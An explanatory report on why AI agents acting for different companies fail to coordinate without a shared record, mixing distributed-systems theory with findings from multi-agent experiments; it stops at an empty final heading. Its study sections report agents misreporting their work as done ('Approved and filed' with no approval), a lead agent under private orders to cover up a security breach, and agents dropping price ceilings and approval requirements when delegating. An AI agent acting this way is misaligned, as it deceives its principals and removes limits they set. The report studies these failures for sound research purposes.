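# Coordination failures between AI agents that answer to different owners and share no common record

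## What it means for AI agents to work together under different owners

An AI agent is a software system that works on a task over many steps with little human help. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, negotiate with suppliers and book freight, and these agents will eventually deal with agents that belong to other owners. The two agents then share a task, but each follows its own owner's instructions, reads its own owner's files and writes a log that the other cannot open. Coordination between them can fail even when both work as intended. A common record is a single account of the task's state and history that all participants can read and accept as authoritative. Without one, the owners may be unable to agree on what happened.

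### Agents, principals and separate governance

An AI agent differs from other uses of a language model because it works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes three repeating steps in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, and observes the outcome. The language model does the planning. The software around it turns the model's output into actions, such as a database query or an order, and feeds the results back to the model. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense. "Planning" here refers to a pattern of output and does not imply human-like understanding.

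An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for and takes instructions from. "Owner" means roughly the same in everyday speech, though a principal need not own the software. A manufacturer that rents its purchasing agent from a vendor is still that agent's principal.

Agents are separately governed when different principals control their instructions, permissions and shutdown, regardless of how many agents there are or which vendors supply them. Two copies of the same model are separately governed if each is controlled by a different company, but ten agents from five vendors are not if one IT department controls them all. The principals are usually different companies, but Reid and colleagues also allow for divisions or teams inside one business, if each has its own authority and perhaps its own aims.

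### What the owners divide between them

In a hypothetical case, a pump manufacturer needs 400 bearings by 06:00 on Friday, or its production line stops. Its purchasing agent orders them from a supplier's sales agent and books a truck through a carrier's scheduling agent. The manufacturer has separate contracts with the supplier and the carrier, which have no contract with each other. Each company logs only its own side of these dealings.

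Information is the most obvious thing the three companies keep separate. The purchasing agent has the hour the line stops, the sales agent has the packing status, and the scheduling agent has the trucks' locations. Each agent's private state is the files, instructions, credentials and logs that it holds and the others cannot inspect.

Each agent also has authority over different decisions. Only the purchasing agent may change the truck booking, because the manufacturer is paying for it. Only the sales agent may release the goods, and only the scheduling agent may send a different truck. An agent can therefore have the information needed to fix a problem but lack the authority to act on it.

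*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) sorts joint tasks into cooperative ones, where the owners want the same outcome, competitive ones, where they want opposed outcomes, and mixed ones in between. The bearings order is mixed while the two companies negotiate the price, and becomes cooperative once they agree on it, because everyone gains if the truck arrives on time.

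Conflicting interests can cause coordination failures, since a buyer and a seller have reasons to mislead each other, but divided information and authority are enough to cause them even when agents are cooperating. In the cooperative part of their experiments, Shekkizhar and colleagues found agents reporting documents as "not provided" when another agent had them but nobody had asked it.

The delivery can fail in the same way, with no bad faith anywhere. The purchasing agent's instructions are to alert a human buyer if a change endangers the Friday deadline, and to check the carrier's tracking page shortly before the truck is due. The drive takes ten hours. The three logs, side by side, look like this:

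| Time | Manufacturer's log | Supplier's log | Carrier's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wed 16:00 | Ordered 400 bearings, ready Thu 14:00; booked collection for Thu 12:00–18:00 | Accepted order, ready Thu 14:00 | Accepted booking for Thu 12:00–18:00 |
| Wed 20:00 | | | Assigned a truck, arriving Thu 15:00; updated tracking page |
| Thu 11:05 | New ready time, 17:00; still inside the collection window, so no alert; replied "Noted" | Packing fault; sent customer new ready time, 17:00; customer accepted | |
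| Thu 15:30 | | | Goods not ready after 30 minutes' wait; truck left; next truck Fri 09:00; updated tracking page |
| Thu 16:50 | | Goods ready | |
| Fri 04:00 | Checked tracking page: collection Fri 09:00; alerted buyer | | |

The line stopped at 06:00 because no agent had compared two times, 15:00 and 17:00. Each agent had acted correctly according to its own log. The sales agent told its customer about the delay and had no dealings with the carrier. The purchasing agent checked that the new time fell within the window it had booked. The scheduling agent sent a truck within that window and applied the company's usual waiting rule.

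### What a common record does

A common record would have served three purposes here. The first is to show the current state of the task. If it had shown both the truck's arrival time and the new ready time at 11:05 on Thursday, the purchasing agent would have had almost four hours to ask for a later truck. But a record helps only if some agent has the duty to check it and the authority to act on it, so someone must still assign both.

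A shared record also has to preserve its history. A page that displays only the latest values would end up showing "collection Friday 09:00" without the earlier ready time on which the booking depended. The source of an entry matters as much as when it changed. Reid and colleagues describe an episode from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share a workspace. One agent invented a contact list of 93 people. Another, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a suitable name, and the agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four of them searched for the list for four days, while humans kept telling them it didn't exist. All of them could read the shared folder, but nothing in it recorded who had made the file or on what evidence.

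The third job is to establish who authorised what. The supplier's log records "Noted" as the customer's acceptance of a later ready time, while the manufacturer's log records it as a receipt. Who pays for the wasted trip, and perhaps for the stopped line, may depend on which reading is right and on whether the purchasing agent had the power to accept new terms. In *From Conversations to Commitments*, a design study by two IBM employees, Eberhardt and Habiba (2026) argue that a business commitment needs a link between the exact terms accepted, the authority behind the acceptance and the resources set aside for it. They point out that a compliance check can succeed and an acceptance can be valid even though the check covered an earlier offer than the one accepted. A digital signature ties an entry to an account but doesn't establish whether the account holder may bind the company.

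Several familiar tools resemble a common record. One is a message channel, which carries statements from one agent to another. In the delivery, the channel worked perfectly, and the message about 17:00 immediately reached the only company the supplier had reason to tell. But each side kept its interpretation of the message in its own files.

A company's private log can preserve history and approvals in great detail, but other companies cannot read it. They also have no particular reason to trust it when money is at stake, since the company that keeps it could have altered it or left things out.

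The carrier's tracking page is a dashboard, a display of selected current data. It showed the 15:00 arrival from Wednesday evening, but it had no information about the bearings, and each update erased the previous one. Even a dashboard drawing on all three companies' systems would be no more accurate than their data, and someone would still have to decide whose figure counts when two companies disagree.

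Eberhardt and Habiba call a record "shared" if authorised participants can obtain and verify the entries relevant to them. The companies don't have to open all their files to each other or keep a single log in one agreed order. Confidentiality can greatly reduce what is shared. In Eberhardt and Habiba's worked example, an airline books stranded passengers into three competing hotels. Each hotel may see only its own exchange with the airline, so only the airline can connect all three deals. The researchers leave it to a future experiment to test whether a shared record would then work better than careful one-to-one exchanges with equally good evidence, so the case for common records still rests more on argument than on measurement.

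### Who can impose a control

If the three companies wanted such a record, someone would have to require it, and who could do so depends on how the agents are governed. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent in the system and can impose any control by itself. If the pump factory, the bearing works and the trucks all belonged to one group with one IT department, that department could order the three agents to write to the same log, set the format of their messages, or shut them all down. Reid and colleagues warn that companies may place themselves in this tier by mistake. For example, a firm may have built its customer service agent for human customers, but its system includes an outside agent as soon as a customer sends one.

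Under federated governance, several organisations run their own agents under agreed common rules. Each organisation still controls its own agents, but controls over what passes between them have to come from the shared framework. This framework consists of an agreement, which can set out who is liable, how disputes are resolved and what words such as "delivery" mean, and technical components such as message formats, a way to verify identities and perhaps a log that no participant can secretly change. The participants may negotiate the rules among themselves, or a marketplace may set them as a condition of entry. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine despite involving two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, because both countries work within an international framework. No single participant can impose a control on the rest.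 If the agreement requires no joint log, each organisation keeps its own records, and these are not combined by default.

In open environments, agents interact without a shared framework or an authority over all of them. A company can restrict what its own agent may do and treat everything it receives from other agents as untrusted. It can also adopt voluntary standards and prefer partners that have done the same, but it cannot make anyone else adopt them.

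The bearings order does not fit neatly into this scheme. Two pairs of companies have contracts, so the three are not strangers on the open internet. But the supplier and the carrier have no agreement with each other, and neither contract covers logs or how agents should report changes. Until all three companies sign a shared agreement, they are effectively in an open environment when it comes to imposing a common record.

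### How far such agents are in use in 2026

The parts of the example already exist separately. The freight company Flexport announced on 16 November 2026 that all its clients could connect their own AI agents to its platform, according to Newsroom America's *Flexport Opens Its Freight Platform to AI Agents With MCP* (2026). Those agents can track shipments, search rates and book at a negotiated rate without a person opening the platform. On the carrier's side, FreightWaves' *J.B. Hunt works with Overroute to launch freight execution platform* reports that agents coordinate millions of loads across the business units of J.B. Hunt, a large American trucking company.

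Deals with an AI agent on each side are harder to find. Reid and colleagues consulted companies for a snapshot of mid-2026 and found that deliberately connected agents were rare even inside a single organisation. Walmart used agents from Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, but people responded on the suppliers' behalf. Freight brokerage seems similar. A booking agent described in FreightWaves' *AI booking agent aims to give freight brokers an 'Iron Man suit'* negotiates with carriers by email and text, and an executive at its maker said the carriers generally think they are dealing with their usual broker. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a one-week marketplace in December 2025, agents acted for both buyers and sellers and struck 186 deals over employees' belongings. The agents represented different people, but those people all worked for Anthropic.

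The clearest sign of movement is the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard that lets agents find each other, exchange messages and delegate tasks. The Linux Foundation, which hosts A2A, announced on 9 April 2026 in *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) that the number of supporting organisations had grown from more than 50 to over 150 in a year. By 17 August the protocol was in production in supply chains, finance and mobile phones, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). One of the Agentic AI Foundation's examples crosses a company boundary. Tencent's WeChat is integrating with the phone assistants of Huawei and other manufacturers so that a user can start a message or a call through the assistant, with dual authorisation.

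These announcements come from the protocol's promoters, and an organisation can support a standard without letting its agents deal with another company's. Still, A2A is probably the best guide to how such agents will be connected as they spread. The Linux Foundation says it lets agents coordinate complex work "without sharing internal memory". Companies with secrets will want that, but it means the protocol by itself gives them a way to exchange messages while each side's account of the task stays in its own files.

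## Why exchanging messages does not create a common record

Two agents cannot build a common record just by exchanging messages if messages can go missing. Computer scientists showed decades ago that this is true no matter how many confirmations the agents exchange. The same research explains the alternatives available to companies and why some companies may not want them.

### The coordinated attack problem

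The standard illustration is a puzzle that the database researcher Jim Gray published in 1978. Two divisions of an army camp on two hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no plan yet and can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or captured on the way. General A sends "attack at dawn" and the message arrives. A cannot tell whether it arrived, so A will not attack until B confirms. B confirms but cannot tell whether the confirmation arrived. Since A won't attack without it, B needs A to confirm the confirmation, and so on.

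*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gives a short proof that no number of confirmations is enough. Suppose some set of rules guarantees that the two generals attack together or not at all, and that they once attack after k messages have arrived. The sender of the last message cannot tell whether it arrived, and so attacks either way. Because the rules guarantee a joint attack, the other general must also attack even if that message never arrives, so k − 1 messages would have been enough. Repeating the argument removes every message, until the generals attack without having received any. But they had no plan to attack, so this is impossible. The rules can therefore keep the guarantee only if the generals never attack.

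What the generals lack is common knowledge. Halpern and Moses define knowledge through possibilities: an agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation that fits what the agent has observed so far. Write Eφ for "everyone knows φ", E²φ for "everyone knows that everyone knows φ", and so on. Common knowledge of φ is then the whole infinite series:

Cφ = Eφ and E²φ and E³φ and …

Each message that arrives adds at most one level of knowledge. After the first, B knows of the plan, and after the reply, A knows that B knows. The generals can reach any finite level this way, but Halpern and Moses prove that a guaranteed joint attack requires every level. They also prove more generally that if messages can fail to arrive, those that do arrive cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have been common knowledge without them.

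Even reliable delivery does not create common knowledge if the delivery time is uncertain. In another of their examples, a message always arrives, either at once or after ε seconds, and neither machine can tell which. The sender has to wait ε seconds to be sure that the receiver has the message. The receiver doesn't know when that wait began, so it has to allow another ε seconds before it can be sure that the sender knows. Each further level of knowing what the other knows adds another ε seconds. With a shared clock, the message can state when it was sent. If both sides also know that delivery takes at most ε seconds, the sending becomes common knowledge once that time has passed.

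Under the strict definition of common knowledge, even people in one room never gain common knowledge of anything new, because they don't all take in a spoken sentence at exactly the same instant. Halpern and Moses conclude that most joint work needs less than this. It is often enough that everyone learns a fact within a few seconds of everyone else, or that if one side acts, the other very probably does too.

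### Repeating a message and acknowledging it

Suppose the bearing supplier's agent and the carrier's agent want to add an evening collection. The supplier has to keep a loading crew late and the carrier has to send a truck, and either one wastes money if it acts alone. They take turns sending a total of n messages, each a reply to the one before, and each message arrives with probability p. Each side acts only if it received every message due to it.

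Suppose two agents take turns sending n messages, each of which arrives independently with probability p, and each agent acts only if it receives every message it expects. If a message before the last is lost, its receiver does not reply, so both agents are missing a message and neither acts. If only the last message is lost, its sender acts but its receiver does not. The agents therefore disagree with probability pⁿ⁻¹(1 − p). With p = 0.99, this is 0.0099 for two messages and about 0.0091 for ten.

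Eight extra acknowledgements make almost no difference. The small improvement is misleading because it comes from exchanges that broke down earlier and left both sides idle. Whoever sends the last message still faces a 1% chance that it failed, however long the exchange was.

Repeating the last message reduces the chance of disagreement far more. If the sender transmits it r times and each copy gets through or fails independently, that chance falls to pⁿ⁻¹(1 − p)ʳ.

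| Exchange, with p = 0.99 | Messages | Both act | Only one acts | Neither acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal and confirmation | 2 | 98.01% | 0.99% | 1.00% |
| Proposal and nine alternating acknowledgements | up to 10 | 90.44% | 0.91% | 8.65% |
| Proposal once, confirmation three times | up to 4 | 99.00% | about 1 in a million | 1.00% |
| Proposal five times, confirmation five times | up to 10 | almost always | about 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 10 billion |

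This depends heavily on the assumption that copies fail independently. If the carrier's server is down all afternoon, five copies sent in the same second will all fail, so the sender should space them out or use a second channel. Each copy also needs the same reference number, because otherwise a receiver may book five trucks.

In practice, one acknowledgement is useful because it lets the sender know when to stop repeating the message. A third or fourth layer of acknowledgement mostly adds ways for a sound deal to collapse. It also matters which company sends the last message, because that company may end up acting alone. A loading crew waiting for a truck that never comes probably costs less than a truck's wasted trip, so the supplier should send the final confirmation.

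### Two-phase commit

Databases face a similar problem when one transaction changes records on several machines and either all or none of the changes must take effect. The classic solution, two-phase commit, puts one party in charge of deciding whether the changes take effect. *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) describes it in detail. The deciding party has a narrower role than a coordinator that serves all users of a task and sees all their requests. If the manufacturer's agent took charge of adding the evening collection, the steps would be as follows.

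1. The manufacturer's agent asks the supplier's and carrier's agents to prepare.
2. Each of them either refuses or sets aside what it needs, such as a crew or a truck. In the second case it writes its promise to permanent storage and replies "prepared".
3. If everyone is prepared, the manufacturer's agent records "commit" in its own permanent storage. If anyone refuses or stays silent too long, it records "abort".
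4. It sends the decision to the others, who carry it out.

A participant can withdraw on its own until it replies "prepared". After that it has to wait for the decision, because another participant may already have committed. With three participants, counting the manufacturer, a successful round takes six messages: two requests to prepare, two replies and two notices of the decision.

Two-phase commit is consistent with the proof about the generals because it provides a weaker guarantee. It ensures that no participant commits if another aborts, but it sets no deadline for all of them to act. For a short while, one database may show the new transaction and another may not. Halpern and Moses call this interval a "window of vulnerability".

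The interval can also become very long. If the manufacturer's agent fails after the other two agents have replied "prepared", they cannot tell whether it recorded "commit" or "abort", so the crew and the truck stay reserved until it recovers. Gray and Lamport point out that appointing a replacement is difficult because a participant may then hear from two parties that both claim to be in charge.

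Engineers have proposed several repairs. Three-phase commit, according to *Fast Commitment for Geo-Distributed Transactions via Decentralized Co-coordinators* (2023), adds a round in which participants acknowledge the decision before they carry it out. Gray and Lamport's Paxos Commit uses 2F + 1 decision-makers and keeps working as long as F + 1 of them do, so a group of three can survive one failure. Even Paxos Commit needs messages to arrive reasonably promptly. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that if messages can take arbitrarily long and one machine may fail, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that the machines will eventually decide and that their decisions will agree. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) often favors plain two-phase commit in which each participant is a group of replicated machines, so that a single crash matters less.

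These repairs deal with crashes, but companies have other reasons to hesitate before letting a trading partner control the decision. Gray and Lamport assume that a failed machine stops without taking wrong actions or losing its stored data. A trading partner may benefit from delay. Once the carrier has promised a truck, a manufacturer in charge of the decision could keep it waiting while looking for a cheaper one. The manufacturer would also hold the record that settles whether there was a deal. Replicating the decision-maker across five of the manufacturer's own servers would not solve either problem.

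The carrier could protect itself by letting its promise expire, say at 16:00. But a "commit" sent at 15:59 might go missing, and the manufacturer would think it had a truck that the carrier had already released, which is the coordinated attack problem again. The carrier has to accept either a possible long wait or some risk of disagreement, and it can reasonably refuse to let another company choose for it.

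### Why two logs may not merge into one sequence

If the companies cannot guarantee agreement as they go, they might hope to reconstruct events afterwards by combining their logs. Here the obstacle is the order of events, which Lamport analysed in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* in 1978. Clocks on separate machines are never perfectly accurate, so Lamport defined "happened before" without them, using three rules:

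- If two events occur in the same process, the earlier one in that process happened before the later one.
- The sending of a message happened before its receipt.
- If a happened before b, and b happened before c, then a happened before c.

Two events are concurrent if these rules put neither before the other. In that case neither could have influenced the other through the system.

Suppose a contract lets the manufacturer cancel an order until the supplier ships it. The manufacturer's log shows a cancellation at 11:05:02, followed by the arrival of a shipping notice. The supplier's log shows the shipment at 11:05:01, followed by the arrival of the cancellation. Because the messages crossed, Lamport's rules place each event before the receipt of the message about it but don't order the cancellation and the shipment relative to each other. If the two clocks may differ by three seconds, the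 timestamps can't show which came first either. Even if both logs are complete and honestly kept, they fit either order, so they don't establish whether the manufacturer owes for the bearings.

Lamport also showed how to produce a single order. Each process keeps a counter, increases it between events and attaches its value to every message. A receiver moves its own counter past the value in the message. Sorting events by counter, with a fixed rule for ties, gives a sequence that never puts an effect before its cause. The events determine only the partial order, so different counters can give different sequences. Two companies can agree in advance to accept whatever order the counters produce, and that may be all a contract needs, but the order would be a convention and would not show which event came first.

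The method also misses anything that happens outside the system. In Lamport's example, a person makes a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who makes a second request on another. The system may put the second request first because it has no record of the call. Such calls are common in business. Well-synchronised clocks help when events are further apart than the possible clock error. This was true for most of the bearings delivery, where the important entries were hours apart. When agents exchange several messages a second, events will more often be too close together for the clocks to order. Signatures and joined logs, discussed later, can show who wrote an entry and whether someone changed it, but they cannot establish the order of events if nobody observed it.

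### How people keep common ground

People coordinate all the time without infinite levels of knowledge. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) gives the example of two pianists playing a Mozart duet, who have to agree on what they are playing and keep adjusting to each other's tempo and volume. Both depend on common ground, the paper's term for mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. Partners have to update their common ground from moment to moment, through a process called grounding.

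In a conversation, one person says something and the other gives evidence of having understood it, such as a nod, an "uh-huh", a paraphrase or a next remark that makes sense. They stop checking when they believe they have understood each other well enough for the purpose at hand. They can stop this early because a misunderstanding usually shows up in the next few sentences and is easy to repair.

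Some forms of evidence are stronger than others. In the bearings delivery, the purchasing agent replied "Noted" to the new ready time, which showed only that the message had arrived. If the supplier had required a reply stating when the truck would now come, the purchasing agent would have had to check the tracking page and would have found the problem.

Two people who talk face to face can see and hear each other's reactions immediately. People who write to each other can't, although the writer can revise a message and the reader can go back to it. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, notes that people therefore put more into each message when they write letters or emails than when they speak. A misunderstanding can then affect a whole plan before anyone can object. Agents that exchange complete proposals have the same problem, and they work quickly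 enough to act on a bad one before a person reads it.

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) extends the idea from conversation to teamwork. People on a team need to predict one another, and they can because they share relevant knowledge and assumptions. Their teamwork rests on a "basic compact", an often unspoken agreement to make coordination easier. A human sales clerk who reported a three-hour delay might well have asked whether the truck driver knew. The sales agent's only compact was its instructions, which did not include asking. Companies that want this behaviour from agents they don't control probably have to write it into a contract.

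### How far the theory explains the failures of AI agents

The bearings delivery could have succeeded without common knowledge. At 11:05 on Thursday, one of the three agents knew the truck would arrive at 15:00, and another knew the ready time was 17:00. Together they had what Halpern and Moses call distributed knowledge that the truck would come too early, because anyone who knew everything the three agents knew would have known it. Distributed knowledge is the lowest level in Halpern and Moses's hierarchy. It would have been enough for a single agent with authority over the booking to know both times, and no theorem rules this out.

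In many recorded failures of AI agents, the messages arrive and things go wrong afterwards. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) describes two agents that had to find a route across a seven-by-seven street map, where only one of them could see the walls. That agent swapped rows and columns and listed walls in the wrong places. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, and the two agreed on a route around obstacles that did not exist. More acknowledgements would only have confirmed the mistake. This case falls outside the formal theory, in which an agent can only know what is true, because the agents agreed on something false. In more than 2,500 runs with agents that did act for different principals, Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case of an agent going back to a source to check another's factual claim.

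Classical protocols assume that a message is either right or wrong. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that language models break this assumption, because meaning can drift over several rounds without an obvious error in any of them. Two-phase commit can establish that both sides committed to "delivery on Friday", but not that they mean the same thing by "delivery".

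Other failures come from outdated information. On a test network of household-type devices, *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (2026) found that agents copied whole task descriptions into their messages, and that the copies diverged within minutes. Adding a shared, versioned file store fixed this. According to *Token Coherence* (2026), the common frameworks for teams of agents avoid stale copies by having a central program put the full updated document into the next prompt of every agent that might need it. Agents that answer to different owners have no central program with access to all of their prompts.

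The order of events, which Lamport studied across separate processes, can also cause failures inside one piece of software. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a bug in which the PraisonAI framework added the user's message to the chat history only after the model had processed a handoff, so the receiving agent found no task.

When messages can be damaged, repeating them or sending them by several paths still makes the information more likely to arrive intact. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 29,000 runs in which researchers deliberately introduced faults into agents' messages. Teams without a hierarchy kept a success rate of 53%, because the information could reach its destination by another path, while chains and hierarchies kept about 3%. In 21% of the failures, there was no immediate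 sign that anything had gone wrong, so the agents would not have known to resend.

In theory, a shared store is a very strong solution. Halpern and Moses point out that if several processors base their knowledge on the contents of one common memory, whatever one of them knows is common knowledge. But this assumes that they all keep reading it. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tested agents that shared a store but had not been told that other agents existed. They succeeded jointly only through that store, and only if they wrote down their intermediate results and looked again after their partner had written. Whether they looked again depended on an ordinary instruction about the workspace, which reduced GPT-6 Astra's result from 50 of 50 test worlds to 1 of 50.

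## How agents lose track of what the others hold and have done

Agents with different owners usually have no shared record, so they can learn about each other only through messages. Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded more than 2,500 runs of such agents and sorted the failures into 20 kinds. Many of these did not require a lie or a lost message. A benchmark for pairs of coding agents and a home network run by three agents help show which failures depend on separate owners and which would also occur inside one company.

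### How the runs worked

The study's lead authors work at Salesforce, which sells customer-management software and AI agents. They ran each agent in its own container, a sealed software environment with its own files, credentials and network access. No agent could open another's files, but each could look up the others in a directory, send them messages and wait for replies. One agent, the lead, filed the final result. The agents were commercial coding tools (Claude Code, Codex and Cursor) running models such as Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6.

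The 488 scenarios belong to eight families, and nearly half of them are legal work:

| Interests | Family | Scenarios | Typical task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Legal | 224 | Write a memo from documents that several specialists hold |
| Cooperative | Customer management | 48 | Resolve a customer's request and update the database |
| Cooperative | Risk management | 19 | Answer a question about recent events when only some agents can reach the web |
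| Cooperative | Evolving enterprise | 83 | Answer data requests while new specialists keep joining |
| Mixed | Software engineering | 46 | Approve a release when each agent has different permissions |
| Mixed | Security | 10 | Investigate an incident that one agent has private orders to cover up |
| Competitive | Commerce | 32 | Trade vehicles, hold an auction or settle a payment dispute |
| Competitive | Contract negotiation | 26 | Agree on terms while keeping price limits private |

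Shekkizhar and colleagues scored each run on three layers. The environment layer covers what the agents did, such as the commands they ran and the files they changed. The deliverable layer covers whether the final result was correct. The conduct layer covers whether each agent served its own principal, for example by keeping secrets and not inventing facts. Scoring all three layers let the researchers check an agent's claim that it had no access to a document against the contents of its container.

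The study shows that these failures happen, but the researchers make no claims about how often. Software and analysis agents did much of the tagging. People checked the tags that mattered most, but the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed other failures. They also ran all Anthropic models in Claude Code, so they cannot fully separate a model's effect from that of the tool around it.

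### Finding the agent with the missing piece

Every agent could see a directory of its peers, but many lead agents never wrote to any of them. Whether they did depended largely on the wording of the task. Leads tended to ask for a document only when the assignment named the specialist who held it.

One Claude lead reviewing an employee handbook contacted neither of its two peers because neither had requested the memo. It considered whether to send them its work, but not whether they had something it needed. In the 46 runs in which Codex leads sent no messages, they gave no reason and never mentioned the other agents.

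An agent that doesn't know what the others hold can put a false statement into the finished document. In an antitrust case, a Codex lead had to compare estimates of market share. Its memo listed an expert's report and a spreadsheet of sales data as "not provided". The technical specialist had the report and the financial analyst had the spreadsheet, but the lead had contacted neither. A lawyer reading the memo might well have blamed the client for not sending the files.

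Another Codex lead handled a similar gap well. Its assignment mentioned eight attached sources, but it counted only four in its folder. It listed those four to the communications analyst and asked about the rest, although the assignment had not told it whom to ask.

Asking doesn't help if the other agent misjudges its own abilities. In one risk-management task, the team had to find out who won the 2026 World Cup, which was too recent for the models to know. Only one analyst, running in Cursor, could reach the web. Its built-in browsing tool failed twice, so it told the lead it had no web access and suggested asking two colleagues, who really had none. It never tried an ordinary web request from the command line. A Codex analyst in the same position did, and reported that Spain had beaten Argentina 1–0.

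### Asking for it

A lead agent may contact the right peer but ask the wrong question. Shekkizhar and colleagues saw leads summarise documents from their own folders and ask a specialist to analyse those, even though the specialist was useful because it held different information. In one case, a Claude lead briefed its technical specialist on a confidential memo from Brussels. The specialist exposed the mismatch by replying that it did not have the memo and that its only document was an internal investigation report. Other specialists answered from the briefing without mentioning that they had never seen the document behind it, so a lead could mistake its own summary for a second opinion.

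Limits can also get lost when one agent delegates work to another. The researchers found that agents dropped or loosened price ceilings, caps on renewals and requirements for approval. Suppose the pump manufacturer's agent may pay at most $20 per bearing, but asks a broker's agent for 400 bearings by Friday without mentioning the price limit. The broker's agent can then follow its instructions exactly and still pay more than $20 per bearing.

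Agents that talk freely may still fail to mention what only they know. Psychologists study this problem in human groups with "hidden profile" experiments. Every member receives some shared facts that point to a plausible wrong answer, plus some facts that nobody else has. The group can find the right answer only by combining these private facts. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) cites a review of 65 studies in which groups mostly discussed what everyone already knew, and did far worse than groups whose members had all the facts. According to *Consilience* (2026), groups of language models reproduce many of these failures on HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks. The members of these groups want the same outcome, so conflicting interests cannot be the cause.

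*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* points out that human groups do better when their members know who has which expertise. A directory of agents is supposed to provide this knowledge, but it helps only if its entries are accurate and agents check them.

### Using the answer

An agent may receive a correct and complete answer but fail to pass it on. In a customer-management task, a lead agent handling a request for a special discount asked the legal specialist whether an official review existed. The specialist sent one that approved the deal with conditions, including price protection for at most 12 months and a 7% renewal cap. The lead never passed the review to the agent in charge of the customer database. Every message had arrived, but the final entry lacked the decision, the limits and the evidence for them.

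Other teams never reached a result. Some leads kept repeating a request after the peer had replied that the item was unavailable. In the evolving-enterprise scenarios, all the agents on a team sometimes kept questioning one another and never filed anything.

### Filing the result

Lead agents often filed before everyone had replied, and did so more often as teams grew. In another run of the market-share case, a Cursor lead waited four times and then filed its memo. The technical specialist, which held the expert's report, was waiting for the financial analyst. By the time the specialist finished its assessment, the lead had closed the task, so the specialist saved the work in its own folder, where the lead could not read it. Leads could not tell from their tools whether a peer was still working or stuck.

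The two sides' final records may also contradict each other, or themselves. In a security scenario, an analyst's data showed that the attack had come through the machine vpn-gw-2. The lead agent, which had private orders to cover this up, had isolated vpn-gw-1 instead. The analyst objected, and its written report named the correct machine. But the analyst entered vpn-gw-1 in the field for the isolated machine, although it had no confirmation that anyone had contained the attack. Software that reads only that field would find no sign of a dispute.

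An agent can also reach the right conclusion but lack the power to enforce it. In one case, a release agent refused to show a security agent the full list of packages for a software release. The security agent could not rule out a malicious package, so it filed "block", but the release agent filed "ship". The procedure did not make the security agent's decision binding on the release agent.

Some filings described things that had not happened. In a contract negotiation, a specialist reported "Approved and filed", but its lead found no approval at the location the specialist gave. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes other agents that often reported reaching goals they had not reached. A false report does more damage than a chatbot's wrong answer because people and other agents treat it as a record of what was done and plan their next steps around it.

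Two agents negotiating a cloud-computing contract avoided these problems with little effort. Before filing, the buyer's agent sent the seller's agent the exact terms it would enter, so that "our two copies reconcile line by line". The seller's agent confirmed them. The message protocol did not require this exchange, and many other pairs skipped it.

### Why no agent went back to a source

No agent went back to a source to test a peer's claim, but agents sometimes checked claims in other ways, by repeating a calculation or comparing a claim with their own files. Several noticed contradictions.

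Isolation explains only part of this. If the only copy of a report is in a peer's container, the lead can ask for the text but cannot open the file. But in a World Cup run where all the peers had web access, the lead still accepted quotations they had sent from news sites without opening any of the pages. It filed its answer with the note "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions". The quotations happened to be genuine.

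Agents seem to check each other's claims more when the evidence is easy to reach. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave three agents a shared code repository, a message board, and a bug to fix, along with a test that no correct fix could pass. When one agent posted a diagnosis that pointed to a line of code, the others typically opened the file before they agreed or changed course. Zhang doesn't give a rate, and the task differed from the one Shekkizhar and colleagues used, so the comparison is only suggestive. It is still evidence that agents sometimes check each other.

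An agent can also notice a discrepancy and still handle it wrongly. In one dispute over a $428 payment, the buyer's and seller's agents gave the escrow platform's agent different tracking numbers. The platform's agent noticed this and refused to pay the seller, but it accepted the seller's unsupported claim that the parcel's destination matched the order. The seller's own record showed a different postcode. Accepting the claim ruled out a refund under the platform's policy, so the platform held the money when it should have returned it to the buyer.

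Agreement between agents can reinforce a mistake because it looks like confirmation. In a World Cup run where no agent had web access, two agents compared their failed attempts and concluded that no one on the team could find the answer. They were right, but the same reasoning can make a team stop searching when one agent has access and wrongly believes it doesn't. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports that among agents reading a shared feed, acceptance of a rumour stayed above 50% whether they decided by majority vote or left the decision to a judge that could read the original material. *Agents of Chaos* describes a circular check in which agents asked a possibly hijacked Discord account to confirm that nobody had hijacked it.

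Agents did check each other's work when the procedure required it. In one software task, a release agent had to test each model file that a training agent submitted. It rejected the first version because the outputs differed, and approved the release after later versions matched exactly. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that a group of agents is only as reliable as its least reliable member unless checking is built into the protocol, for instance through message formats that record where a claim came from.

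### What the outcome scores missed

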